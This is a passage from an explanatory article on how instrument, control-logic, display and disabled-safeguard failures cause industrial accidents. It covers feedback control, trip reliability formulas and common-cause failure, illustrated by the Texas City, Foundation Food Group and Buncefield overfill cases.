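# Control-system and interface failures as causes of industrial accidents

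## How process plants are measured, controlled and protected

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and pipelines run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure levels, pressures, temperatures and flows, controllers adjust valves and pumps in response, and a few operators watch the process on screens and step in when something goes wrong. Some industrial accidents start, or become much worse, because an instrument gives a wrong reading, the control logic triggers the wrong action, screens don't show the plant's state clearly, or someone has disabled a shut-off. For example, a fuel tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed in 2005 after its gauge and shut-off had both failed.

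Accidents rarely have a single cause, so an accident counts here as a control-system or interface failure if it would probably not have happened, or would have been much smaller, had the instrument read correctly, the logic been sound, the display been clear or the disabled safeguard been in service. This is a judgement, and investigators can disagree. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*, which draws on a national accident database, also counts accidents at plants that had no suitable sensor. These made up 150 of the 345 cases studied closely, and most would fail the narrower test because there was no instrument to give a wrong reading. Deliberate attacks on control systems are a separate subject.

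### One tank, from transmitter to trip

A process plant might have a tank 10 metres high. Liquid runs in through an adjustable valve, and a pump draws it out at whatever rate the next part of the plant needs. The engineers want the level to stay at 6 metres.

A transmitter, an instrument that turns a physical quantity such as level or pressure into a signal, sits near the bottom of the tank. It measures the pressure of the liquid above it, converts that into a level and sends the result down a wire as a current. The current is 4 milliamps when the tank is empty, 20 when it is full and 13.6 when the level is 6 metres. Because the level is inferred from pressure, it will be wrong if the liquid becomes lighter or heavier than the engineers assumed. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns of this weakness in a related type of gauge and advises plants to measure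 as directly as they can. For example, measuring the flow of water is a more direct check on cooling than detecting whether the pump is running.

The signal goes to a controller, the device or program that reads a measurement and moves a valve, pump or heater. The controller compares the reading with the set point, the value at which it tries to hold the measurement, and adjusts the inlet valve. A screen shows the level and the valve position to the operator, the person who watches and runs the process from a console. (Pipeline companies call this person a controller. Below, a controller is always a device.)

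If the level rises to 8 metres, an alarm alerts the operator to act, in this case by closing the inlet. HSE puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at one in ten, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred.

The tank's trip, also called an interlock, activates at 9 metres. A trip automatically shuts down or isolates equipment when the process passes a limit. This one has its own level sensor, logic and shut-off valve, so a fault in the control equipment does not necessarily disable it. The separate valve matters because, as HSE cautions, a valve built for control may not shut tight.

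Sensors, logic and actuators (the valves and motors that carry out commands) can all fail, though not equally often. In reliability records from ten international oil groups for 1981 to 2009, cited by the French Ministry of Ecology, sensors accounted for 42 per cent of malfunctions in automated control and safety systems, logic for 8 per cent and actuators for 50 per cent. These percentages partly reflect what the database contained, since it covered some 900 models of valve and nearly 1,000 of sensor but only ten of logic unit. HSE also says that actuators are frequently the most unreliable part of a trip.

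### Feedback control

The simplest controller moves the valve in proportion to the error, which is the set point minus the reading. For example, with a set point of 6 metres, the inlet valve might be half open when the level is right and open a further 20 percentage points for each metre the level falls short. If the next unit then draws more liquid, and the valve must be 60 per cent open to keep up, the level settles at 5.5 metres, because the controller holds the valve at 60 per cent only while the level is half a metre low.

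A stronger response shrinks the offset but makes the process swing. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, show this on a simulated process after a change of set point. Proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the change uncorrected, and at a gain of 8 the process becomes unstable. The usual remedy is a second term that adds up past error:

u(t) = Kp × e(t) + Ki × ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ

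Here u is the controller's output (the valve opening), e is the error, Kp and Ki are constants that engineers tune, and the integral is the running total of the error since the start. While the level is even slightly low, the total grows and the valve keeps opening. The valve can come to rest only when the error is zero. In the tank, the running total eventually supplies the extra 10 points of opening, and the level returns to 6 metres. Åström and Murray report that engineers sometimes call this result "the magic of integral action", and prove that it holds for any process that settles.

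Controllers of this family are very common. Åström and Hägglund (2019) make an educated guess that billions of control loops are installed each year, and a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper found that 97 per cent belonged to the family. The full version, PID, adds a third, derivative term that extrapolates the trend of the error. Most plants do without it. In a survey of Chinese power-station units, 94 per cent of controllers used only the proportional and integral terms.

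However, the guarantee of zero error applies only to the reading, which may be wrong. If the transmitter reads a metre low, the controller holds the reading at 6 metres while the liquid is at 7. A flatline, a reading that stays constant while the real quantity changes, does more damage. Suppose the reading sticks at 5.9 metres and Ki is 2 percentage points per metre per minute. The error stays at 0.1 metres, so the integral term opens the valve by 0.2 percentage points a minute. A valve that began half open is fully open after 250 minutes, however full the tank is by then. Throughout, the screen shows a level close to the set point. An operator who looked beyond the normal-looking level reading could still catch the fault with a mass balance, which compares what flows in, what flows out and what should have accumulated.

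### DCS, PLC and SCADA

A large plant has thousands of such loops. A distributed control system (DCS) is the network of computers and screens that runs them from the control room. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a supervisory layer that sends set points to local controllers and collects data from them. Engineers also nest loops, so that the measurement in one determines the set point of another. A bad reading can then disturb equipment some distance from the faulty instrument.

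A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs control or shut-off logic for a machine or unit. Many distributed control systems contain PLCs, as do supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which remotely monitor and control spread-out assets such as pipelines and power grids. A SCADA control centre polls its field stations at set intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example. The readings a pipeline operator sees are therefore always slightly out of date, and they depend on a radio, telephone or satellite link as well as on the sensors.

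### Failures that announce themselves and failures that stay hidden

If the wire from the tank's transmitter breaks, the current drops to zero. That is below the 4 milliamps that indicate an empty tank, so the control system can flag a fault at once. A transmitter stuck at 13.6 milliamps is harder to detect because it gives a plausible reading of 6 metres.

The same difference matters even more in a trip, because a trip is idle most of the time. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, distinguishes failures by their effect. Some shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, and people usually notice those immediately. The dangerous ones stay hidden until somebody tests the trip or a demand occurs (an occasion when the plant needs a trip or other safeguard). For example,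 the tank's shut-off valve may stand open for years, and if it has seized in that position, production continues as before.

People also create hidden failures. Hauge and colleagues mention technicians who leave the small valve between a sensor and the process closed, or who leave a bypass in place after finishing a job. A bypass, also called an inhibit or override, deliberately disables an alarm or trip. Automatic self-tests find some of these faults, but never all of them.

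Design can turn a hidden failure into a visible one. If hydraulic pressure holds a shut-off valve open against a spring, a loss of pressure closes the valve and stops the plant. If the valve instead needs pressure to close, the same loss disables the trip, and nobody may notice. Engineers generally prefer the first arrangement, even though it causes unnecessary shutdowns, each followed by a restart with its own hazards.

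### How often a trip fails, and how often an accident follows

For dangerous hidden failures, engineers estimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safeguard does not work when the plant needs it:

PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures, and T is the interval between proof tests, which check whether the trip still works. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, derive the formula in a few lines. A device with a constant failure rate has failed by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). While λt is below about 0.1, this is very nearly λt, so the probability climbs in an almost straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. On average a fault arises midway between tests, which gives the division by two.

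If the tank's trip suffers a hidden failure once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year) and technicians test it annually, its PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, so it fails on one demand in a hundred. If the company extends the test interval to four years, the PFD rises to 0.04, even though the equipment is unchanged.

The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses invented figures for a valve that a plant tests fully only once every four years, which gives a PFD of 0.032. If technicians also move the valve part of the way every three months, which they can do without stopping production, the PFD falls to 0.015. Even hourly movements could not lower it below 0.014, because a partial movement never reveals a failure to close completely. Green and Bell list other gaps in testing, such as tests that skip the thin pipes connecting an instrument to the process, which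 can block.

The second formula gives the frequency of accidents:

accident frequency = demand rate × PFD

HSE does not accept a claim that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years. It treats such a failure as the start of the accident sequence. If the tank's controls drive the level too high once in ten years and the operator misses one alarm in ten, the trip is needed once in 100 years, a demand rate of 0.01 a year. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails on one demand in 100, so the tank would overflow 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

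The formula for predicting accidents from hidden safeguard failures works only for safeguards that the plant seldom needs. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that tests reveal faults before the safeguard is needed. When the product reaches 2, the formula predicts one accident for every hidden failure, which is the highest possible figure.

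### Common-cause failure

The estimate of one overflow in 10,000 years comes from multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities. The chance that two safeguards both fail equals the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. The second factor equals the second safeguard's ordinary probability of failure on demand (PFD) only if the two are independent. A common-cause failure, one fault or practice that disables several safeguards at once, can push the second factor close to 1.

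If every control failure in the tank example comes from a stuck transmitter, and the high-level alarm uses the same transmitter, the alarm never sounds when it is needed. The trip must then act once every ten years, and the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. If one mistaken calibration procedure has disabled the trip's sensor as well, the tank overflows once every ten years.

Adding a second, identical trip helps less than it seems to. Two trips with a PFD of 0.01 each, either of which could stop the flow alone, ought to fail together on one demand in 10,000. A formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg Due to changes during the operational lifetime* (2021), a paper from a maker of control systems, includes β, the share of hidden failures that strike both devices. With perfect tests it reduces to:

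PFD ≈ (1 − β)² × λ² × T² / 3 + β × λ × T / 2

With β at 5 per cent and the tank's figures for λ and T, the result is about 0.0006, six times the naive answer. Shared failures account for 0.0005 of it. Even without them, the combined PFD would be somewhat higher than the product of the two PFDs, because both trips are most likely to be in a failed state just before their common test date. This is why the first term has a 3 in its denominator rather than a 4.

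HSE notes that safeguards tend to share power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and technicians. It recommends physical separation and different technologies, and warns that pairs of identical control processors that check each other are extremely vulnerable. Failure-rate calculations omit much of this risk. IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, requires engineers to quantify random hardware failures but to deal with mistakes in design, software and maintenance by other means. Hauge and colleagues object that these mistakes can be the largest contributor to failure, and that predictions omitting them often give failure rates at least ten times lower than those seen in operation.

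## Vessels overfilled because the level reading was wrong

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance, and for more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it while none came out. Yet the level reading on their screens slowly fell. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the morning in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) from computer records, interviews and instrument tests.

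### The tower at Texas City

The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall and 12.5 feet across. It split raffinate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons, into a lighter and a heavier part. Feed entered near the middle. A pump drew liquid from the bottom, sent it through a furnace and returned it hot. In normal operation, the heavier part flowed to storage through a valve near the base, which a controller could adjust to keep the liquid level steady.

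The level instruments covered only the bottom of the tower. A transmitter measured the level from 4 feet above the base (0 per cent) to 9 feet (100 per cent), so a reading of 50 per cent meant 6.5 feet. One alarm used the transmitter's signal and sounded at 72 per cent, or 7.6 feet. A separate switch should have set off a second alarm at 7.9 feet. Workers could also check the level by eye through a sight glass. The tower had no level measurement above 9 feet and no trip to stop the feed if the level rose too high.

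BP knew about some of the faults in this equipment. Dark residue had made the sight glass unreadable for several years. Operators had reported that the transmitter read inaccurately, but technicians could not repair it while the unit was running because its isolation valves leaked. BP replaced those valves during the shutdown, but supervisors then decided there was too little time to repair the transmitter and postponed the job until after the start-up. On 22 March technicians began to check the critical alarms, but a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was about to start.

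Filling began at 2:15 the next morning, and the first alarm sounded at 3:09. The switch's alarm never sounded, and nobody noticed that it hadn't. The night operator stopped the feed when the transmitter read 99 per cent, equivalent to 8.95 feet. The CSB later calculated from a mass balance that the liquid was at about 13.3 feet. The first alarm stayed on for the rest of the night and all morning, so it could give no further warning.

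The written procedure called for a level of 50 per cent. Operators usually filled above that because they worried that if the level dropped too far, the furnace would lose its flow of liquid and its tubes could overheat. In 15 of the unit's 19 start-ups since April 2000, including this one, the level rose beyond the transmitter's range, and in eight of them it stayed there for more than an hour.

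### Why the reading fell

The day shift resumed the start-up at 9:51 a.m. After a muddled conversation about which storage tanks were full, the day operator believed he should not send heavy raffinate to storage and kept the outlet valve closed. The CSB's figures for the next three hours show how far the displayed level differed from the actual level in the tower. The actual levels were calculated afterwards because no working instrument could measure them at the time.

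| Time | Displayed reading | Level it implied | Real level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter worked by buoyancy. Its sensing element was a displacer, a weighted cylinder that hangs in the liquid. Liquid pushes up on the cylinder with a force equal to the weight of the liquid it displaces:

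F = ρ × g × A × h

Here ρ is the liquid's density, g is the acceleration due to gravity, A is the cylinder's cross-section and h is the length of cylinder under the liquid. As the level rises, more of the cylinder is submerged and it hangs more lightly. The transmitter converts this loss of weight into a level, but to do so it needs a value for the density, which a technician sets during calibration. If that value is ρcal and the cylinder's full length is L, then:

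reading = (ρ / ρcal) × (h / L)

Once liquid covers the whole cylinder, h stays equal to L, so the second fraction is 1 and the reading depends only on ρ / ρcal. Another hundred feet of liquid on top makes practically no difference. But heating the liquid makes it less dense, so it pushes the cylinder up less strongly. The cylinder then hangs more heavily, as it would if the level had dropped, and the transmitter shows a lower level.

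The level reading fell by about one-fifth, from 97 per cent at the restart to 78 per cent. If density alone caused this, the liquid around the displacer had lost about a fifth of its density. That is plausible, because hexane, one of raffinate's main components, loses roughly that much between room temperature and 150°C, and the furnace was returning liquid to the tower at up to 153°C.

Poor calibration made the falling reading believable. If technicians had set ρcal to the density of the hot liquid, ρ / ρcal would have been at least 1 throughout the warm-up, and the display would have stayed at the top of its range. The CSB photographed the instrument with its calibration set for a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.8, but cold hexane's is only about 0.66. This setting would make the transmitter read low. It cannot explain the whole error, though, because the formula gives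 a reading of about 83 per cent for a submerged displacer in cold hexane, and the operator saw 97 per cent.

The day operator told investigators that he considered the tower safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. A display stuck at 100 per cent might therefore have made him stop and check, but it might also have made no difference, since many earlier crews had carried on with the level out of range.

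He also had reason to trust the falling reading, because he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up and liquid circulated to other equipment. The second alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm the reading, and neither the procedure nor the training materials gave the level at which the alarm should have sounded.

A constant level reading can also mislead operators. In 1994 another tower in the same unit overfilled because of a blockage at its bottom pumps. Its level reading rose to 91 per cent and stayed there while operators struggled for 24 hours to bring the level down, until three relief valves opened. The wrong reading in 2005 was harder to doubt because it was changing in the expected direction.

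### The mass balance

The tower held 154,800 gallons when full, or about 911 gallons per foot of height. At 10:10 a.m. feed was entering at 20,000 barrels a day. A barrel is 42 gallons, so this is 35,000 gallons an hour:

35,000 ÷ 911 ≈ 38 feet an hour

With the outlet closed, the feed would raise the level through the transmitter's 5-foot span in about eight minutes. Between 9:51 a.m. and 1:04 p.m., it would raise the level about 124 feet.

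To calculate a mass balance, an operator would have had to read the flow into the unit on one screen and the flow out on another. The control system did not compare the two flows, and the start-up procedure neither told operators to calculate a mass balance nor explained how.

The outflow reading was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving through the closed valve when little or nothing was. Even with that false figure, the calculation gives a rise of about 30 feet an hour, which is incompatible with a level drifting down from 97 per cent. The operator might have supposed that some of the feed was filling pipes and heat exchangers, since the night shift's log did not make clear that these were already full. But by 1:04 p.m. more than 110,000 gallons had gone in, nearly three-quarters of the tower's capacity.

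The simple sum comes out somewhat below the real level. The tower began the morning with 13.3 feet of liquid, and the operator drained about a foot of it over three minutes at 9:40. Adding the feed gives 67 feet at 11:16, which matches the CSB's figure. After that the sum is lower than the CSB's figures, giving 88 feet rather than 98 at 11:50 and 122 rather than 140 at 12:42. By 1:04 p.m. some liquid was flowing out. Allowing for that, the sum gives about 133 feet, 25 feet short of the real level.

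Thermal expansion probably explains most of the gap between 133 and 158 feet, which opened as workers lit two more furnace burners at 11:16 and increased the fuel at 11:50. The liquid's volume would have to grow by 19 per cent. A liquid that loses a fifth of its density grows by 25 per cent, so the smaller increase is consistent with a tower that was hot at the bottom and still cool at the top. The calculation assumes a steady feed, and a higher rate for part of the morning could account for some of the difference. However, the feed at 1:02 p.m. was 20,500 barrels a day, close to its rate three hours earlier.

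Heat was therefore raising the real level and lowering the displayed one at the same time.

### How the tower overflowed

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose to 33 pounds per square inch (psi). The rising liquid had compressed the gas above it, but the crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, as it had in earlier start-ups. They vented some gas and cut the furnace fuel. The day operator had also begun to worry that no heavy raffinate was leaving the tower. He opened the outlet valve in steps, and liquid began to flow out at 12:59. Five minutes later, more liquid was leaving the tower than entering.

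By then, draining the tower was making the overfilling worse. The outgoing liquid was hot, and it passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the upper part of the tower heated rapidly. Until then, vapour bubbles rising from below had condensed in the cold liquid near the top. As that liquid approached its boiling point, the bubbles stopped condensing and took up space, so the surface kept rising even though the amount of material in the tower was falling.

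At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside to three relief valves 148 feet below. The weight of the liquid in the pipe added roughly 43 psi at the valves, raising the pressure there from about 21 psi to 64. The valves, set to open at 40 to 42 psi, released about 51,900 gallons in six minutes into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum's own high-level alarm did not register until the explosion. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited at 1:20, most likely from an idling pickup truck. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

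Other instruments could have shown the operators that the tower was overfilling. The CSB cites the distillation specialist Henry Kister, who recommends a second level instrument that reads above the range of the first, or a pressure measurement at the base of the tower. Comparing the pressure at the bottom with the pressure higher up would have revealed that the tower held 158 feet of liquid.

Extra instruments also need maintenance. In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during start-up after a newly installed level transmitter failed while the outlet valve was closed. Two pressure indicators on the tower could have revealed the high level, but neither was working.

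### A bent tube at Foundation Food Group

On 28 January 2021, liquid nitrogen overflowed from a freezer at the Foundation Food Group poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. It vaporised and displaced the oxygen in the room, killing six workers. Two were maintenance workers who had been trying to fix the freezer, and the other four had gone to find out what was wrong or to rescue colleagues. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Liquid Nitrogen Release at Foundation Food Group* (2023) traces the overflow to a bent tube.

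The freezer carried diced chicken through a bath of liquid nitrogen at −196°C. It measured the level with a bubbler, a tube that points down into the liquid while gas flows slowly out of its tip. To escape, the gas must push against the liquid above the tip, so the pressure needed reveals the depth:

p = ρ × g × d

where p is the pressure above that of the surrounding air and d is the depth of the tip below the surface. The control system divides p by ρ × g, allows for the height of the tip and so obtains the level. It assumes that the tip has not moved. If something bends the tube upwards, the depth d shrinks and the system reads the change as a fall in level. Once the tip is clear of the liquid, the gas escapes freely, p drops to zero and the bath appears to be empty.

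After the accident, investigators found the tube bent so far that its tip was above the bath's overflow point. They filled the bath with water to test the controls. The water overflowed, but the control system measured no liquid and called for maximum flow throughout the test. When they fitted a straight tube, the system controlled the level properly.

The freezer also had a trip that should have closed the nitrogen valves when the level was too high, but it took its reading from the same tube. When tested with water, the trip worked with the straight tube but not with the bent one. The freezer's log contains no high-level event from the day of the accident. This was a common-cause failure, because the bent tube both let the freezer overfill and disabled the trip.

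The CSB could not establish how the tube was bent. Its investigators, the freezer's owner Messer and the poultry company tested several explanations, including blows from tools and lumps of frozen chicken, but none reproduced the exact bend. The level control had worked until production stopped at 8:14 that morning, so the damage probably happened during the maintenance that followed. The nitrogen flowed until about 10:15, when a manager and two colleagues closed valves on the storage tanks outside. Up to 6,300 gallons may have escaped.

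A manufacturing defect made the tube easier to bend. The drawings called for two clamps to hold it to the wall of the bath, but the freezer had only one. An engineer had ticked "all support clamps are in place" on a checklist, but he understood this to mean the equipment on the outside of the freezer. The missing clamp is only part of the explanation. When Messer examined 15 other freezers, it found three more bent or damaged tubes, and two of those had both clamps.

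The design was therefore vulnerable even when the manufacturer built it correctly. Linde, which designed the freezer before Messer took over the business, had reviewed its hazards and listed bubbler failure as a possible cause of overflow. The review listed the high-level alarm as one of the safeguards against this, although the alarm relied on the bubbler. The reviewers had grouped several causes of overflow together and written one list of safeguards for the whole group. The high-level alarm and trip could protect against a faulty nitrogen control valve, since the bubbler would still measure the rising level and separate valves could stop the flow. If the reviewers had considered each cause separately, they would have had a better chance of seeing that neither the alarm nor the trip could protect against a faulty bubbler.

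Messer's new design has two independent tubes made of stronger pipe. It also has a temperature sensor at the freezer inlet, which activates the trip if it detects liquid nitrogen where there should be none. The sensor matters because the two tubes work the same way and are in the same place, so one lump of frozen chicken or one careless repair could still damage both.

### Out of range and damaged

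The displacer at Texas City was badly calibrated, but even a perfect one could have shown only that the level was at least 9 feet, not that it was 158 feet. The bubbler in Georgia could measure every relevant level until it bent, after which its reading was unrelated to the liquid level.

These faults need different remedies. At Texas City, a second displacer beside the first would hardly have helped the operators once the liquid had covered both. They needed an instrument with a longer range, or a display that marked any reading near the top of the range as unreliable. At Foundation Food Group, a second sensor of almost any kind would have helped if the trip had used it.

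The direction of the error also matters. The Texas City transmitter never read below 78 per cent. The procedure required operators to leave the outlet valve under automatic control with a set point of 50 per cent, and at that setting the controller would have kept opening the valve. The valve could pass at least 27,500 barrels a day, more than the feed, so automatic control would probably have prevented the overflow despite the bad reading. BP later emphasised the departure from procedure, while the CSB put more weight on why crews departed from it. Crews often ran the valve by hand during start-ups because the level swung so widely. In Georgia, by contrast, the reading was zero, and the controller responded to the apparently empty bath by adding nitrogen as fast as it could.

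Checking a level reading of zero against the flow can reveal that it is false. If a bath still measures empty after a long spell at maximum flow, it has either a leak or a faulty sensor, and a simple time limit on filling could have closed the valves in either case. The plant had a flow meter on the nitrogen supply, but it recorded a total only once every 30 minutes, for this bath and the next stage of the freezer combined.

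## Storage tanks and reservoirs overfilled after gauge and shut-off both failed

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had a second level sensor with its own shut-off, which the freezer in Georgia lacked. In the early hours of 11 December 2005, the tank's gauge stuck, the separate shut-off did not work, and petrol spilled from the roof until its vapour exploded. The two devices failed for unrelated mechanical reasons, so the accident is a good case for examining what makes safeguards independent.

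### The night at Buncefield

Three pipelines supplied the depot, and road tankers took most of the fuel away. Total ran the part of the site that included Tank 912. *Buncefield* gives the fullest account of the accident's causes. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major hazards as the COMAH Competent Authority, published it after the criminal trials.

At 18:50 on the Saturday, a pipeline from a refinery in Essex began delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912, which could hold 6,000 cubic metres. At 03:05 the next morning the level reading stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing in. By 05:37 the tank was full and petrol began to spill from the vents in its roof. If the flow was about 550 cubic metres an hour throughout, roughly 1,400 cubic metres had entered since the reading froze, almost a quarter of the tank's capacity.

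Security cameras soon recorded white vapour coming from the walled area around the tank. There was no wind, and the cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across. Passers-by and waiting tanker drivers noticed it and alerted the staff. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and the cloud exploded almost immediately. A spark from the pump probably ignited it.

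More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody. It happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

### How a servo gauge sticks

The displacer in Tank 912 moved up and down with the petrol, unlike the one at Texas City, which hung in a fixed position. It was suspended on a thin wire wound round a drum at the top of the tank. When the liquid rises, it supports more of the displacer's weight and the pull on the wire drops. A motor then winds in wire until the pull returns to normal, and the gauge calculates the level from how far the drum has turned.

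A servo gauge measures the position of a drum, which matches the liquid level only while the drum turns freely. If a gear binds, a bearing wears or the wire winds badly, the drum stops and the reading stays at its last value while the liquid rises past the displacer. The French Ministry of Ecology notes that mechanical level sensors are prone to wear, fouling and jamming. Faulty level and position sensors featured in 39 per cent of the refinery accidents in its study of sensors.

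Tank 912's gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August 2005, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and 11 December. The operators often freed it by "stowing", which meant raising the displacer to the top of its travel and letting it settle again. This restored the reading and left no sign that anything was wrong. Sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, whose technicians got the gauge moving but never established why it stuck. The technicians noted stiff gears and drum bearings that needed changing, but nobody changed the bearings. Only some operators logged the sticking, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

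The gauging system had three high-level alarms, set at successively higher levels. All three relied on the gauge, which had stuck below the lowest, so none could sound. This was dangerous because the operators "worked to alarms", filling a tank until an alarm sounded. Each of the eight operators did this differently. When storage space was short, they sometimes let the level pass the second alarm, and occasionally the third.

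### The switch and its padlock

The last safeguard was a separate high-level switch, set above the three alarms. It should have sounded another alarm and closed valves on the incoming pipelines. Inside the tank, a weight hung from the switch, above the floating deck that covered the petrol. As the tank filled, the deck would rise and lift the weight, raising a magnet that would operate a pair of electrical contacts.

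The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, fitted a lever on the outside so that the switch could be tested every month without overfilling the tank. Lifting the lever raised the magnet and set off the alarm, just as a full tank would. The lever was normally horizontal, but it could also be lowered to test switches that detect a low level. The lower position had no use on Tank 912. With the lever down, internal stops prevented the magnet from rising far enough to operate the contacts, so the switch could not trip however high the petrol rose.

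In an earlier TAV design, the lever sat in a slot and a padlock merely gave extra security. In 1996 the company introduced a lever without the slot, so only the padlock kept it from dropping out of its horizontal position. The instructions still described the padlock as a security feature. Motherwell fitted the new switch to Tank 912 on 1 July 2004, and its staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off.

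The routine test could then disable the switch. A technician would lift the lever, hear the alarm, record a pass and let go, after which the lever could fall into the disabled position. Testing the switch more often would therefore have achieved nothing, although frequent testing normally makes a trip more dependable. After the accident TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

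A working switch would have stopped the flow before 05:37, whether or not anybody in the control room had noticed the stuck gauge.

### What the operators could see and stop

The gauging system had a single screen, which could fully display only one tank at a time. Operators stacked several windows on it and brought forward the one they wanted. On the night of the accident, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back, behind four others.

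Even an operator who looked at the unchanging level reading might not have been alarmed, because a steady level is normal in a tank that is not being filled. Two pipelines were delivering large batches of unleaded petrol, and the COMAH Competent Authority found evidence that the operators were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

The Buncefield operators also did not know how fast the petrol was arriving. They controlled only one of the three pipelines. Staff elsewhere controlled the other two, including the one feeding Tank 912, and the Buncefield operators had no access to the SCADA system that showed the flow. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. For a tank with 1,000 cubic metres of space left, that increase cuts the filling time from 109 minutes to 67.

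The increase in flow probably did not cause the overflow. In the 24 minutes between 05:37 and 06:01, 220,000 litres would have spilled at the lower rate and 360,000 at the higher. If the actual figure was not much above 250,000, the flow most likely rose after petrol had already started to spill. But the increase shows how little information the operators had. In theory they could estimate the flow from how fast the level rose, but with a stuck gauge the estimate would have been zero.

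Macleod (2025) explains in *Buncefield* that the control room staff did not trust the gauges, so they brought in an alarm clock. They worked out from a tank's remaining space and filling rate when it should be nearly full, and set the clock for that time. This was a sensible improvisation, but it worked only for the pipeline whose flow they controlled.

The screen also had a red "stop" button meant to close the valves beside all the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several operators did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button. To stop the pipeline feeding Tank 912, operators would have had to telephone another terminal or use an emergency call point on the neighbouring site. A working button might have reduced the spill, although the valves could have taken several minutes to close. It could have prevented the overflow only if somebody had first realised that the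 tank was filling up.

### How much protection Tank 912 had

Fourteen stickings in 102 days is a rate of about 50 a year:

14 × 365 / 102 ≈ 50

Most of these did not threaten an overflow, because the tank had room or somebody noticed in time, but one ended in an overflow. If the switch was disabled throughout the 102 days, that single overflow suggests that the tank needed a safeguard beyond the operators' watchfulness roughly once in 102 days, or about 3.6 times a year. One event is a weak basis for a rate, and the true figure could be several times lower, but the comparison below does not depend on it because every row uses the same figure. The comparison also assumes, as for the earlier example tank, that operators miss one alarm in ten and that a working trip fails on one demand in a hundred.

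| Safeguards | Overflows a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm with its own sensor, working switch | 3.6 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0036 | about 280 years |
| Alarms that use the gauge, working switch | 3.6 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.036 | about 28 years |
| Alarms that use the gauge, disabled switch | 3.6 × 1 × 1 = 3.6 | about 100 days |

Tank 912 was in the last row. Someone who knew only that it had a gauge, alarms and an independent switch would have put it in the first row, and counting the three alarms as separate safeguards would have made it look even safer.

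The overflow rate in the middle row, one every 28 years, is also far too high for a petrol tank beside an industrial estate, and this was one tank among many. The gauge would have needed a proper repair even if the switch had worked, because a trip that has to act several times a year is doing the job of the ordinary controls and has no backup if it fails.

The gauge and the switch were mechanically independent, so a jammed drum in the gauge could not move the switch's lever, but the same people and routines were supposed to keep both working. Motherwell looked after both devices, and the site had no reliable way of recording faults in either. By early April 2004 site staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use without a working switch until July. The neighbouring Tank 911 had run without one for at least nine months. The COMAH Competent Authority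 points out that each device's failings increased the reliance on the other, and that managers never considered the two together.

One operator asked for a back-up switch because the gauge had become unreliable. A second switch of the same type would probably have made no difference if the same contractor had fitted it without its padlock. Control Global's *Prevent Tank Farm Overfill Hazards* mentions a tank in Kuwait where the gauge and the independent alarm had also failed. The article suggests that poor maintenance and testing were to blame, and says that tank farms get less money when budgets are tight because they do not earn any.

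A disabled shut-off switch looks like a working one, so the one at Buncefield could stay disabled until the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. It was therefore no great coincidence that both safeguards were out of action on the same night.

### Checking the flow against the level

AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2006), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives a plain rule for these situations. If you are pumping into a tank and the level does not rise as you would expect, stop the transfer and find out what is happening. A computer can apply the same rule by calculating a mass balance continuously:

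discrepancy = (V₂ − V₁) − (Qin − Qout) × Δt

V₁ and V₂ are the volumes the gauge shows at the start and end of a period Δt, and Qin and Qout are the average flows in and out. When the gauge and the flow meters are accurate, the discrepancy stays close to zero.

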